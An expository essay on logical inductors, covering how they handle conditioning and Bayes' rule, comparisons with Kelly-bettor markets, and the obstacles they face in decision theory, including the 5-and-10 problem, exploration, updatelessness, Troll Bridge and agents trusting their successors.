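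Because logical inductors are closed under conditioning, Bayes' rule still works for hypothetical questions. To find a sentence's price if "PA is consistent" were an axiom, one can divide the price of the conjunction of the two sentences by the price of "PA is consistent". Every theorem about logical inductors applies to these ratios, so they converge and become calibrated in the same sense as ordinary prices. In the limit they are the conditional probabilities of a coherent distribution, so a reasoner who had the limiting prices could learn from observations by ordinary conditioning.

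A conditional price is the ratio of two prices from the same day, and both keep changing, so the theorem does not make today's conditional price a forecast of tomorrow's price after a proof of B. The theorem also allows correct responses to a new axiom other than the conditional market. A logical inductor built from scratch over PA plus B may settle on different prices for sentences that PA plus B leaves undecided.

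It does, however, protect a logical inductor from Demski's simple troll, which proves "A implies T" for one theorem T after another and so drives a Bayesian's probability for A to zero. Suppose an efficient program lists the troll's statements, and on day n we condition the market's prices on the first n of them. All the statements are theorems of PA, so the conditional prices are again a logical inductor over PA. If A is undecidable, its conditional price therefore converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1.

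The limit is the same as it would be without the troll. "The first n statements are all true" is itself a theorem that a program can write down quickly, so its price on day n approaches $1 as n grows, and dividing by that price then makes almost no difference. A reasoner with a fixed computable prior cannot become confident of the coming theorems fast enough to keep the troll from distorting her opinion of A, but a logical inductor can, because the probabilities it conditions keep improving.

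### A market that follows Bayes' rule

A market of Kelly bettors follows Bayes' rule exactly, so using a market does not by itself lead to a departure from the rule. These bettors are named after John Kelly, who proposed in 1956 that a gambler who wants her money to grow as fast as possible in the long run should maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth. Suppose a ticket for a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and a ticket against it pays $1 if the claim is false. A Kelly bettor who believes the claim to degree p spends a fraction p of her money on tickets for it and the rest on tickets against it.

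Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock studied prediction markets of such bettors in 2012. Let q be the price of a ticket for the claim, so that a ticket against it costs 1 − q. A bettor with wealth w buys wp/q tickets for the claim and w(1 − p)/(1 − q) tickets against it. One ticket of each kind always pays $1 between them. If the bettors trade only with one another, the number of tickets of each kind must therefore equal their total wealth, W. Adding up the tickets for the claim gives

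q = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) / W.

The price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

If the claim turns out to be true, a bettor's wealth changes from w to w × p/q. Conditioning changes the probability of a hypothesis in the same way. The bettor's share of the money corresponds to the probability of the hypothesis, p to the probability the hypothesis gives the evidence, and q to the overall probability of the evidence.

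Two bettors, each with $1, bet on the coin that is either fair or double-headed. The first is sure that it is fair, and the second is sure that it has two heads. A ticket on heads costs 75 cents. After one head, the second bettor owns two thirds of the money, and after two heads she owns four fifths. These fractions equal the probabilities that conditioning gives for the coin being double-headed.

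A Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of several hypotheses and reweights them by Bayes' rule, is equivalent to a market of Kelly bettors. Each Kelly bettor bets on every question according to a fixed set of beliefs, and her wealth changes only when an answer arrives. The traders in a logical inductor don't have to bet on every question or follow fixed beliefs, and their wealth can change before an answer arrives.

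### Betting on only some questions

Garrabrant illustrates the first freedom with a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 1 and the odd-numbered bits are hard to predict. In a simple version, the two hypotheses are Kelly bettors, Eve and Otto, who start with $1 each. Eve is certain that every even bit is 1 and treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses. Otto knows all the odd bits and treats the even bits as fair coin tosses. The table gives the price of a ticket on each bit's actual value.

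| After | Price of the correct ticket | Eve's wealth | Otto's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| bit 1 | 75 cents | $0.67 | $1.33 |
| bit 2 | 67 cents | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| bit 3 | 75 cents | $0.67 | $1.33 |
| bit 4 | 67 cents | $1.00 | $1.00 |

This cycle never ends, so even after a million bits, the corresponding Bayesian mixture gives the next even bit only a two-thirds chance of being 1. Eve wins 33 cents from Otto on each even bit and loses it to him on the next odd one. She has to keep betting on the odd bits because a hypothesis in a mixture must assign a probability to every bit, including those it can't usefully predict.

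Now suppose that Eve can skip the odd bits. Otto has nobody to bet against on those bits, so the price of each one reflects what he knows. Eve still wins on the even bits, but now she keeps her winnings. The price of a ticket on 1 rises from 75 cents on the first even bit to 83, 90, 94 and 97 cents on the next four, and approaches $1. The market learns to predict the whole sequence, although neither bettor could do so alone.

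Sitting out has the same effect as agreeing with the market, since a Kelly bettor whose belief p equals the price q keeps the wealth she started with. But Eve could not write a policy of sitting out into an ordinary hypothesis, because a hypothesis must have probabilities of its own and the market price depends on everyone else's beliefs and wealth.

The traders in a logical inductor can choose their questions, as Eve does here. One of them could buy a share of "this bit is 1" at every even position. If the price stayed at 67 cents, the trader would gain 33 cents each time and so exploit the market. A logical inductor's prices for the even bits must therefore approach $1.

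Garrabrant's version of the example is worse for the Bayesian. Suppose Otto agrees with Eve about most even bits, but gives every fourth even bit a 90% chance of being 0. Over eight bits, his four correct predictions of odd bits multiply his wealth relative to Eve's by 16, and his one bad prediction divides it by 10, so it grows by 60% in each cycle. The mixture eventually follows Otto almost completely and gives every eighth bit only about a 10% chance of being 1, even though that bit is always 1.

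In a logical inductor, success on the odd bits cannot make up for endless mistakes on the even ones. Suppose we add Otto's strategy to the trading firm, even if no program could compute the odd bits. The limits on the firm's gains and on its traders' losses still hold, so the trader that bets on the even bits can win only a limited amount, whatever Otto does. The prices of those bits must therefore approach $1.

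### Selling before the answer arrives

A Kelly bettor's wealth changes only when a bet is settled. If A is undecidable, bets on A are never settled, so her beliefs about A never make her richer or poorer. The trader that forces a logical inductor's price for A to converge doesn't need A to be settled, because it makes its money by reselling its shares.

Because traders can resell, today's prices also come to agree with the market's expectations of later ones. If the price of each new sentence predictably rose by 10 cents within a week, a trader could profit by buying early and selling a week later, long before the theorem prover reached any of the sentences. A Bayesian mixture has no counterpart to this trader. It reweights hypotheses according to the probabilities they gave to observed facts, so a hypothesis gains no weight by predicting how the mixture's own probabilities will change.

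### The grain of truth

The mixture can fail because neither Eve's nor Otto's hypothesis is true. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the general problem in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*. Many results about Bayesian learning assume that the prior gives positive probability to the process that produces the observations. Machine learning researchers call this assumption realizability, and game theorists call it a grain of truth. In games, the assumption can contradict itself. If two players of rock-paper-scissors could each predict the other better than chance, and both tried to win, they would make each other's predictions false.

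Even without the assumption, a mixture that gives a hypothesis a prior probability of one half always gives the observations at least half the probability that the hypothesis gave them. If the score is the logarithm of that probability, the mixture's score is never more than log 2 below the hypothesis's, however long the sequence. After n pairs of bits, each hypothesis in Eve and Otto's mixture has given the observations a probability of 1/2ⁿ, and so has the mixture. The mixture is therefore well within the bound, since it scores exactly as well as its members, but it still misses an obvious pattern.

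MIRI lists several failures that this guarantee does not rule out. The probabilities of the hypotheses can oscillate forever, predictions can be badly calibrated, estimates of averages can be arbitrarily far off, and conclusions about hidden variables and causes can be wrong. The example has the first two faults, since the weights alternate forever and events assigned a probability of two thirds happen every time.

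In mathematics, the assumption that the prior includes a correct hypothesis fails however carefully a computable prior is chosen. No computable prior is coherent with Peano arithmetic, so in MIRI's description a reasoner who starts from one and updates on proofs has no correct hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant connect this lack to the endless swings in a trollable reasoner's beliefs. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper version of their work, extends the point to the physical world. A reasoner who is part of the world is smaller than it and cannot store even one complete and accurate model of it, so she must change her beliefs in ways that do not fit the standard Bayesian framework.

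A true hypothesis can be short. MIRI notes that a small reasoner might know the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe but be unable to work out most of what follows from them. Even then, she could not condition on evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by the probability it gives to the evidence, and she could not calculate the second number.

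A Bayesian can reply that these failures come from the prior, not from conditioning. Someone who was sure that either Eve or Otto was right about the whole sequence should give the next even bit a probability of two thirds. If she thought that both might be partly right, her prior should have included that possibility. Suppose she gives a probability of 1% to a third hypothesis that combines Eve's view of the even bits with Otto's view of the odd ones. Each pair of bits halves the weight of the other two hypotheses relative to the third, so after ten pairs the third has a probability of about 91%.

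Solomonoff's prior contains such combinations automatically if both parts are computable, because one program can alternate between two others. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff's predictor can learn a computable pattern in some of the bits even if no program can compute the rest. Their result does not cover some relations between bits, such as a rule that one bit always matches a much later one.

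The reply is right about the rule, and Garrabrant accepts that his complaint applies only if the prior gives the truth a probability of zero. But the reply relies on the prior to include the truth, which can take very many hypotheses. Suppose there are 20 kinds of question, with ten possible rules for each. A mixture sure to contain the correct combination needs 10²⁰ hypotheses, whereas a market needs only 200 traders. A Bayesian who knows in advance how the questions divide can avoid this by running 20 separate mixtures. A market works without that knowledge because each trader selects the questions it bets on.

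In arithmetic, no computable prior can fully meet this requirement. Researchers who want to keep conditionalisation therefore have to do as Eisenstat did and design priors that behave well under conditioning even though they are not coherent with all of PA.

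## Making decisions with a logical inductor

A common way to make decisions is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A logical inductor seems like a natural source of these probabilities for an agent that cannot work out all the consequences of its actions. However, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes two problems with such an agent. It may never find out how good the actions it avoids would have been, and once it has learned a fact, it cannot make the choice it would have wanted to make before learning it. Both problems also affect whether an agent can trust a successor.

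### The choice between 5 and 10

Suppose an agent that values only money must take either $5 or $10 every day. Garrabrant sets its utility at a tenth of the sum, so taking $5 gives 0.5 and taking $10 gives 1. Before choosing, the agent looks up in the market its expected utility if it takes $5 and if it takes $10. It takes $5 only if the expected utility of doing so is higher. Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors, the agent ends up taking $5 forever instead of learning to take $10.

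The two figures are conditional prices. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market, and the others don't have enough to move these prices. This trader keeps the price of a dollar's worth of utility at 1 cent conditional on the agent taking 10, and at 50 cents, which is correct, conditional on the agent taking 5. The agent compares the two prices and takes 5, which voids all bets conditional on it taking 10.

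If the agent had taken 10, the rich trader would have lost 99 cents on every contract it sold at 1 cent. Because the agent takes 5, those contracts are void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same thing the next day. Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process works out each day's choice and payoff before the next day. If it takes longer, the trader can use the same strategy on days that are further apart.

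None of this violates the logical induction criterion. A trader that values taking 10 correctly can buy 1-cent contracts every day, but it never earns anything from them because the low price stops the agent from taking 10. Taking 10 is the only event that could correct the price.

An agent that relies on proofs instead of prices can make the same mistake. *Embedded Agency* describes one that searches for proofs about its two options and takes 10 if it finds nothing useful. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets $5, and if it takes 10 it gets $0". If the agent proves S, it takes 5. The first half of S is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its condition is false. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem (1955), PA then also proves S, and an agent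 that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes $5.

Giving the agent a little doubt about what it will do isn't enough to solve the problem. An agent that almost always takes the left-hand path might allow for a small chance that a cosmic ray will damage its circuits and make it go right. Its estimate for going right would then describe what happens to an agent with damaged circuits, and that outcome could be terrible even if the right-hand path is better.

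### What proofs can repair

Eisenstat replied in a comment on Garrabrant's post that ideas about provability can solve the 5-and-10 example. He proposed requiring the market's prices to follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day, and to give probability 1 to whatever the deductive process has already proved. PA easily proves "if the agent takes 10, its utility is 1". Once the deductive process has proved this, "the agent takes 10 and its utility is 1" must have the same price as "the agent takes 10". The ratio of the two prices is then 1, however small they are, as long as they are not zero, so the rich trader can no longer hold the estimate for 10 at 0.01.

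Eisenstat regarded the example as an illustration, since the interesting decisions are those where the agent cannot prove the results of its actions in time and has to generalise from experience. In such cases, void bets can still keep a false estimate from being corrected. Another commenter suggested adding traders to keep the market's probability for every action above some minimum. Eisenstat answered that this would not make the rich trader lose money, because it loses nothing on a conditional bet unless the agent takes the action.

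He also acknowledged that imagining a rich, hostile trader is worst-case analysis, which researchers use because the market's behaviour is hard to work out in detail. Garrabrant's example shows that the criterion alone doesn't guarantee good decisions, but not how often an ordinary logical inductor would make this mistake.

### Learning by random exploration

The obvious repair is to make the agent try each action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes an action whenever the market's probability for it falls below some small number, say 1%. The price of "the agent takes 10" cannot settle below 1 cent, because at any such price the agent takes 10. As with the sentence about its own price, the market can learn how often the agent does this but not on which days.

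Each time the agent explores 10, the rich trader loses 99 cents per contract. The trader eventually runs out of money, the estimate for 10 rises to its true value, and the agent learns to take 10 on about 99% of days.

Exploration can become rarer over time, but not too quickly. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, by the researcher Alex Appel (2018), gives the condition that the probabilities of taking the action must sum to infinity over all days. An agent that explores with probability 1/n on day n meets this condition because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the expected number of trials stays below two, and the theorems about logical inductors no longer guarantee good conditional estimates.

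Exploration can be dangerous. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions and explores a harmful action 1% of the time will take that action about 100 times, and taking it even once might be a disaster. Garrabrant thinks a more serious problem is that an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken on purpose, especially if somebody is trying to predict the agent.

*Embedded Agency* illustrates this with an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants someone who would not steal even if he could get away with it. A settled habit of stealing would cost the applicant the job, but a single random theft might be profitable because the interviewer could not have foreseen it. If the applicant learned about theft only from random experiments, he would conclude that stealing is profitable.

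Garrabrant makes the point precisely with a new utility function. Let A be the number the agent takes and P(A=5) the market's probability, just before the choice, that it will take 5. The agent's utility is

(A + 100 × P(A=5)) / 1000.

It gets a small reward for taking 10 and a much larger one for being predictable in taking 5. If it settled on 5, its utility would be about 105/1000, or 0.105. If it settled on 10, its utility would be about 0.010. With exploration on 1% of days, the agent sees these results:

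| | P(A=5) | Utility on days it takes 5 | Utility on days it takes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It almost always takes 5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| It almost always takes 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

In both rows, taking 10 yields 0.005 more utility than taking 5. The market sets P(A=5) beforehand, without information about whether the agent will explore, so an exploratory choice never changes that probability. The agent therefore learns to take 10 and loses about nine tenths of the utility it could have had.

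This is a version of Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. People who treat their choice as evidence about the prediction take only the closed box. Garrabrant's agent also evaluates actions by conditional expectation, yet it acts like someone who takes both boxes. Its predictor has exactly the same information as the agent, so given that information, the agent's choice provides no evidence about the prediction.

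The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to copy its moves. If both start by cooperating, the agent's random defections surprise the opponent and get good results, so the agent learns to defect more often. The opponent gradually learns to expect defection and defects too. The agent is now worse off, but it doesn't connect the opponent's defection with its own, because its experiments never coincide with a change in the opponent's prediction.

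### The hidden bit

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor is powerful enough to foresee exploration. Each day, a fair random process sets a bit b to 0 or 1. The agent learns b and then takes 5 or 10. The predictor doesn't learn b in time, but it has far more computing power than the agent and can work out what the agent would do in either case. The agent's utility is

(A + 100 × b × Q) / 1000,

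where Q is the predictor's probability that the agent takes 5 when b is 0. The agent can therefore collect the large reward only when b is 1, but the size of the reward depends on what it would have done if b had been 0. There are four possible policies, with these utilities in thousandths:

| If b = 0 | If b = 1 | Utility when b = 0 | Utility when b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take 10 | take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
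| take 5 | take 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| take 5 | take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| take 10 | take 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The best policy is to take 5 when b is 0 and 10 when b is 1. An agent that uses a logical inductor takes 10 in both cases. When it learns that b is 0, it can no longer get the large reward, and 10 is better than 5. When it learns that b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0, so 10 is again better. The agent averages 10 thousandths, while the best policy averages 57.5 thousandths.

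The agent would do better if it never saw the bit. It would then have to act the same way in both cases, the predictor would reward it for choosing 5, and it would average 55. Good's principle says that free information never lowers the expected value of one's choices, and Hacking used it to justify doing easy sums before betting. The principle fails here because the predictor responds to how the agent would use the information.

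Garrabrant admits that the problem looks contrived but argues that similar situations are common. Someone who will sometimes have a secret may want to behave the same way when she has none, even if this hurts her socially, so that her behaviour gives nothing away. Poker players do this routinely. In a card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob will infer that any hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she always hides her card, Bob says one half and she loses only 25 cents. Once she is holding a low card, however, she does better by showing it.

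Before learning b, the agent in the hidden-bit problem would want to commit to taking 5 if b turns out to be 0. If it could rewrite its own program, it would replace its decision procedure. Garrabrant calls this a failure of reflective stability and considers it a bad sign for any decision theory.

### A prior to go back to

A known remedy for a Bayesian is the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The agent compares whole policies using its prior, instead of choosing the best action given what it has learned, and then does what the best policy prescribes for its present situation. In the hidden-bit problem, the prior gives each value of b a probability of one half, so the agent compares the four averages in the table and picks the policy worth 57.5.

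Garrabrant objects that a logical inductor has no such prior. An old price list contains the beliefs of a less competent reasoner, so the agent can't return to it as a neutral starting point.

The difficulty is greatest when the agent has computed the fact it would like to set aside. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives the payoffs for a standard puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average, but an agent that has already seen heads only loses $10 by paying.

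If the parity of a remote digit of pi replaces the coin, the agent can reasonably give odd and even a probability of one half each before computing the digit. Afterwards, it needs a way to reason about the wrong parity as if it were still possible, even though that parity contradicts arithmetic. Garrabrant had hoped that universal inductors, a variant that starts without axioms, would provide this. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that they do not, because a powerful universal inductor already gives high probability to the true digits as the simplest continuation of the earlier ones.

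In October 2017, Garrabrant restated the problem in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*. In the usual examples of updateless choice, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only facts about the world, so its first self can write down a complete policy for its later selves to follow without further thought. When an agent also learns logic, its later selves are more capable than its first self. The first self cannot list in advance the right response to every theorem they might prove, so it can only choose a complicated program and let that program decide. Garrabrant concludes that the first self has to hand control to something more powerful that it doesn't understand, as a human would when directing an advanced AI system.

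### Choosing a policy early

Demski proposed a partial solution on 1 December 2017 in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. On day n, the agent uses the prices from a much earlier day, f(n), to choose a policy. On day 1,000,000, for example, it might use the prices from day 1,000. The policy is a program that takes day n's prices as input and outputs an action, and the agent then runs it on those prices. The earlier prices therefore determine how the agent uses the information in the later ones, an idea that had also appeared in *Predictable Exploration*.

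The agent still explores, but it explores whole policies, and its exploratory choices look random only to the early market. This should solve the example in which the agent gains by being predictable. If f grows slowly enough, the market on day n has had time to compute which policy the agent picked. When the agent experiments with "always take 5", P(A=5) is therefore close to 1 and the agent earns about 0.105. When it experiments with "always take 10", it earns about 0.010, so its experiments now favour 5.

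The early market also can't predict the hidden bit or the digit of pi, so an agent that uses its prices chooses the policy that is best on average. In the mugging, the agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard for the market of day f(n) to predict.

Policy selection also solves a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. An ordinary agent can work out whether the money is in the closed box, and then has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. The predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty. If f(n) is small enough, however, the early market cannot yet predict what the predictor will do, and the predictor can repeat the agent's calculation of which policy to choose. The agent then does best with a policy of taking only the closed box.

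Demski has to limit how fast the list of candidate policies grows. Some policies on a long list would look excellent only because the early market had overestimated them, and the agent would tend to choose those. If the list grows slowly enough, traders can profit by betting that the top-rated policies are overrated, which brings the estimates down. Demski thought a suitable rate probably existed but did not work it out.

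Choosing f is harder. Suppose the market can work out a certain digit of pi by day 5,000. An agent that faces the mugging on day 1,000,000 pays if it chooses its policy with the prices of day 1,000, but not if it uses those of day 10,000. Using even earlier prices would also handle digits that the market works out sooner, but those prices would be less accurate about everything else. Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" because it includes no principle for choosing f, though he knew of no other trick that solved so many problems at once.

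In a later comment, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use an even earlier market to decide how the early market should choose. Martín Soto replied that extra layers may help in particular cases but don't remove the trade-off. The market has to run long enough to make sensible choices, but the longer it runs, the more likely its prices are to reflect the fact the agent was supposed to ignore. He argued that no general method can find the right stopping point, because finding it requires already knowing which information the agent ought to use. This seems right, and it suggests that any good choice of f will depend on the decisions an agent is likely to face.

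Others came to doubt the goal of full updatelessness. After a discussion with Demski, Appel wrote in *Doubts about Updatelessness* that an agent may be unable to achieve it, as opposed to the partial kind that policy selection provides. In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, its author agrees that an agent with a fixed prior should be updateless if it only wants to do well by that prior. But such an agent may do worse on average in complex environments, because it never escapes its early mistakes and fails to coordinate with other agents.

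### Troll Bridge

Demski believed that one problem defeats policy selection for any f that keeps growing. In this problem, an agent would benefit from crossing a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as part of its exploration. Crossing on purpose is safe. An agent with bad early beliefs may never learn this, because it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up every time.

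An agent with good early beliefs also ends up refusing to cross. Demski credits the argument for this mainly to Eisenstat. Suppose PA proves that the bridge will blow up if the agent crosses. On late enough days the market's prices reflect this proof, so the agent does not cross on purpose. If it crosses at all, it must be exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing leads to an explosion. Once the early market's prices reflect that proof, the agent crosses only when it explores. Choosing a slower f delays this but does not prevent it.

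Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and it did not convince Christiano, who suggested examining what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money were determined to cross. Demski replied that if the market gives every proved sentence probability 1 immediately, the proof bankrupts this trader at once and the argument should hold. If prices only approach 1 after a proof, the argument might fail. Eisenstat's solution to the 5-and-10 example gives proved sentences probability 1, so it uses the kind of market in which the case against crossing the bridge is strongest.

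### Models instead of experiments

Asymptotic decision theory, which Appel explains in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (September 2018), avoids exploration altogether. The agent has a finite list of models of its situation, each a function that takes an agent's program and returns the payoff that agent would receive. In the choice between 5 and 10, for example, one model might return whatever sum the program takes. The agent can use this model to calculate the payoff of "always take 10" without taking 10.

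Each day, the agent puts its own program into every model and discards the models whose predictions don't match the payoffs it has been getting. From the rest, it picks the model whose best strategy has the highest predicted payoff, and follows that strategy. If the payoff is lower than predicted, the model is less likely to pass the next day's test.

With the right model, an agent using this method wins the version of Newcomb's problem in which it can simulate the predictor. The model substitutes "always take only the closed box" both for the agent's own policy and in the predictor's calculation, and correctly outputs a million dollars. But the agent does not pay in counterfactual mugging, so the method does not solve the problem of the hidden bit.

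The list of models has to be finite because the agent always picks the most optimistic model. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock, and an infinite list contains, for every number n, a model that predicts n shocks followed by endless rewards. However many shocks the agent has received, some model still fits its experience and predicts a reward for the next press, so the agent would press forever.

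The paper that introduced the theory also stated a theorem that the method does at least as well as every simple strategy on its list, but Appel found a counterexample. A predictor works out which of two boxes this particular method will choose and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is also shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10 to the agent. The agent calculates that always taking the same box, plain or shiny, would have earned it about $500 a round on average. But it keeps switching unpredictably between the two, never finds the $1,000, and averages about $5 a round.

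One can object that the predictor is unfair because it punishes a way of thinking rather than an action. Appel tried to exclude such cases by considering only models in which the agent would not regret its way of choosing, and conjectured that the method does well in all of them. Several attempts to prove or refute this conjecture failed, and in the 2018 article Appel suspected that it was false.

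### Trusting a successor

An agent that can rewrite its program, or build another agent to act for it, has to judge whether the new agent will choose well. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a self-trust theorem, under which a logical inductor treats its later prices as good evidence. It may not follow that an agent with such beliefs would also be content to let its later self, or a similar successor, make the decisions.

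The theorem does not support this inference, because accurate prices don't guarantee good actions. A successor could correctly price every claim that PA eventually settles and still take $5 every day, because it never tests its estimate for $10. In the hidden-bit problem, the later agent's extra knowledge leads it to do something the earlier agent would have wanted to prevent. The theorem also covers only the inductor's own later prices, not those of a successor that runs a different program.

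An agent's trust in its future self is also approximate, and small doubts add up over a long plan. Suppose an agent would gain by swimming to an island 1,000 strokes away, but would drown if it stopped on the way. If it gives itself a 99.9% chance of continuing after each stroke, its chance of arriving is only about 37%, so it may sensibly stay ashore.

Earlier research studied agents that build a successor only after proving that its actions will be good. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this. To approve a successor that acts on proofs in PA, the agent would have to prove in PA that whatever PA proves about the successor's actions is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this for a given sentence only if it already proves the sentence itself. As Demski and colleagues recount, Stuart Armstrong pointed out the same year that the theorem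 does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that probabilistic agents can trust their successors.

Eisenstat later proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent using a logical inductor comes to expect its next few choices to do at least as well as those of any efficient program that chooses without observing the environment. The result applies only when the agent has an explicit formula for the value of every sequence of actions, which excludes problems involving predictors, and when the number of choices stays fixed.

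Appel's *Probabilistic Tiling* tries to establish trust more generally. Researchers say that a design "tiles" if an agent built that way would choose to keep it, as one tile repeats across a floor. Each day, Appel's agent picks an action and also the program that will make the next decision. The aim is to prove that an agent that maximises expected utility will always hand over to another such agent. Appel needs four assumptions:

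- The agent's expected utility from "whatever I choose" equals its expected utility from the action it actually chooses.
- The environment is fair, so the agent's results depend on its actions and not on how it selects them.
- Before the next decision, the agent can work out what any rival program would do and copy it.
- The agent's present estimates, given a fact it will have learned by the next day, agree with its expectation of the next day's estimates.

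The agent cannot expect a rival program to do better than another maximiser, because it trusts the estimates that the maximiser would make the next day. By then, the maximiser would know the rival's move and could make it too, so it would estimate that it would do at least as well as the rival.

The third assumption matters in cases such as an environment that rewards the agent for performing a dance. If the agent only half remembers the steps and another program can perform them perfectly, the agent has a good reason to let that program choose its actions, even in a fair environment. An agent that can look up each step first can perform the dance itself without giving up its own way of choosing.

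The proof fails if the successor explores. A successor that explores will sometimes take an action it rates below the best, so the present agent can no longer assume that its successor will do at least as well as the rival. But without exploration, the conditional estimates that the proof relies on can be nonsense, as in the choice between 5 and 10. Appel noted this tension but did not resolve it.

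The proof also needs exact equalities that a logical inductor satisfies only in the limit. A commenter objected to the fourth assumption because a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true but undecidable sentence. Appel replied that the proof uses the assumption only for facts the agent learns by the next day, but became less confident in it later in the discussion.

### Trust with a fixed prior

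Demski and colleagues returned to the question in March 2025 with agents that use updateless decision theory. Dai's later version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy in one calculation. If two policies with the same outward behaviour are always equally good, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any policy that includes rewriting its program, another produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because one calculation settles everything and no part of the agent has to trust another. A realistic agent must think again when it meets a new situation, so it has to trust later decisions that it cannot predict.

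Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, comes closer to this. It also judges actions by the prior, but it chooses one action at a time while uncertain about its other choices, so it can coordinate badly with itself. Suppose an agent twice chooses between a red and a green button and cannot remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4.50 and pressing green only $1, so it presses red. An agent that chose both presses together would press green both times.

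Such an agent has a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues can prove that UDT 1.0 has no reason to modify itself if they assume that these coordination failures never occur, but they consider that assumption bold and unjustified, so they replace it with narrower ones. One of these, "faith in joint argmax", is roughly that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving its other decision to a calculation of the best joint plan as by fixing that decision itself. Like Appel's first assumption, it relates the value of a choice the agent hasn't yet worked out to the value of particular actions.

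These theorems start from a fixed prior, which a logical inductor lacks. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed follow-up, proposes replacing the assumption of logical omniscience with a single condition on the inductor. It also weakens faith in joint argmax by allowing the agent to fall short of it, as long as the average shortfall shrinks to zero as the agent learns. But the average can shrink to zero even if the shortfall is large on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, so an agent that built its successor on one of those days could still make a serious mistake.

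## Attempts at a version that updates by Bayes' rule

An updateless agent needs a fixed prior to judge its policies, and a logical inductor doesn't have one. In 2016, Garrabrant proposed a variant called the universal inductor, which he hoped could serve as that prior. Its beliefs obey the laws of probability every day, not just in the limit, and it learns theorems only by conditioning on them. In January 2018, Demski published a prior of Eisenstat's that goes further and uses conditioning for every change of belief.

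### Universal inductors

A universal inductor assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits. On each day n it has a distribution Pₙ, and a program can compute the probability that the string begins with any given prefix, such as 0110. These probabilities determine the probability of any statement that combines claims like "the third bit is 1" using "and", "or" and "not". Garrabrant requires them to form a logical inductor over a deductive process that never outputs anything, so the traders bet on bits whose values are never revealed.

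To build one, we can keep the trading firm and change only how the algorithm sets prices. On any given day the traders mention finitely many bits. Suppose they mention only the first two. The algorithm then has to price four strings, and it treats all later bits as fair coin tosses. Its adjustment rule adds the firm's order for each string to that string's price, then moves to the nearest list of prices that are not negative and sum to $1. By Brouwer's theorem, this rule leaves some list unchanged, such as this one:

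| String | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $0.50 | $0.30 | $0.20 | $0 |
| Shares the firm orders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Adding the orders to the prices gives 2.5, 2.3, 2.2 and 1, and the nearest permitted list of prices is the original one. The firm pays $2 for its shares. It gets $2 if the string begins with 00, 01 or 10, and $1 if the string begins with 11, so the firm can't gain. Nor can it gain at any other fixed point, because it orders the same number of shares in every string with a positive price, and no more than that number in any string priced at zero.

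To reason about PA, we let each bit stand for a sentence and condition Pₙ on the theorems printed by day n. Because logical inductors are closed under conditioning, the result is a logical inductor over PA. Conditioning the same distributions on the theorems of set theory gives a logical inductor over set theory, which is why the original inductor is called universal. Garrabrant left open how far two universal inductors can disagree in the limit. He asked whether each must give every finite string at least some fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it.

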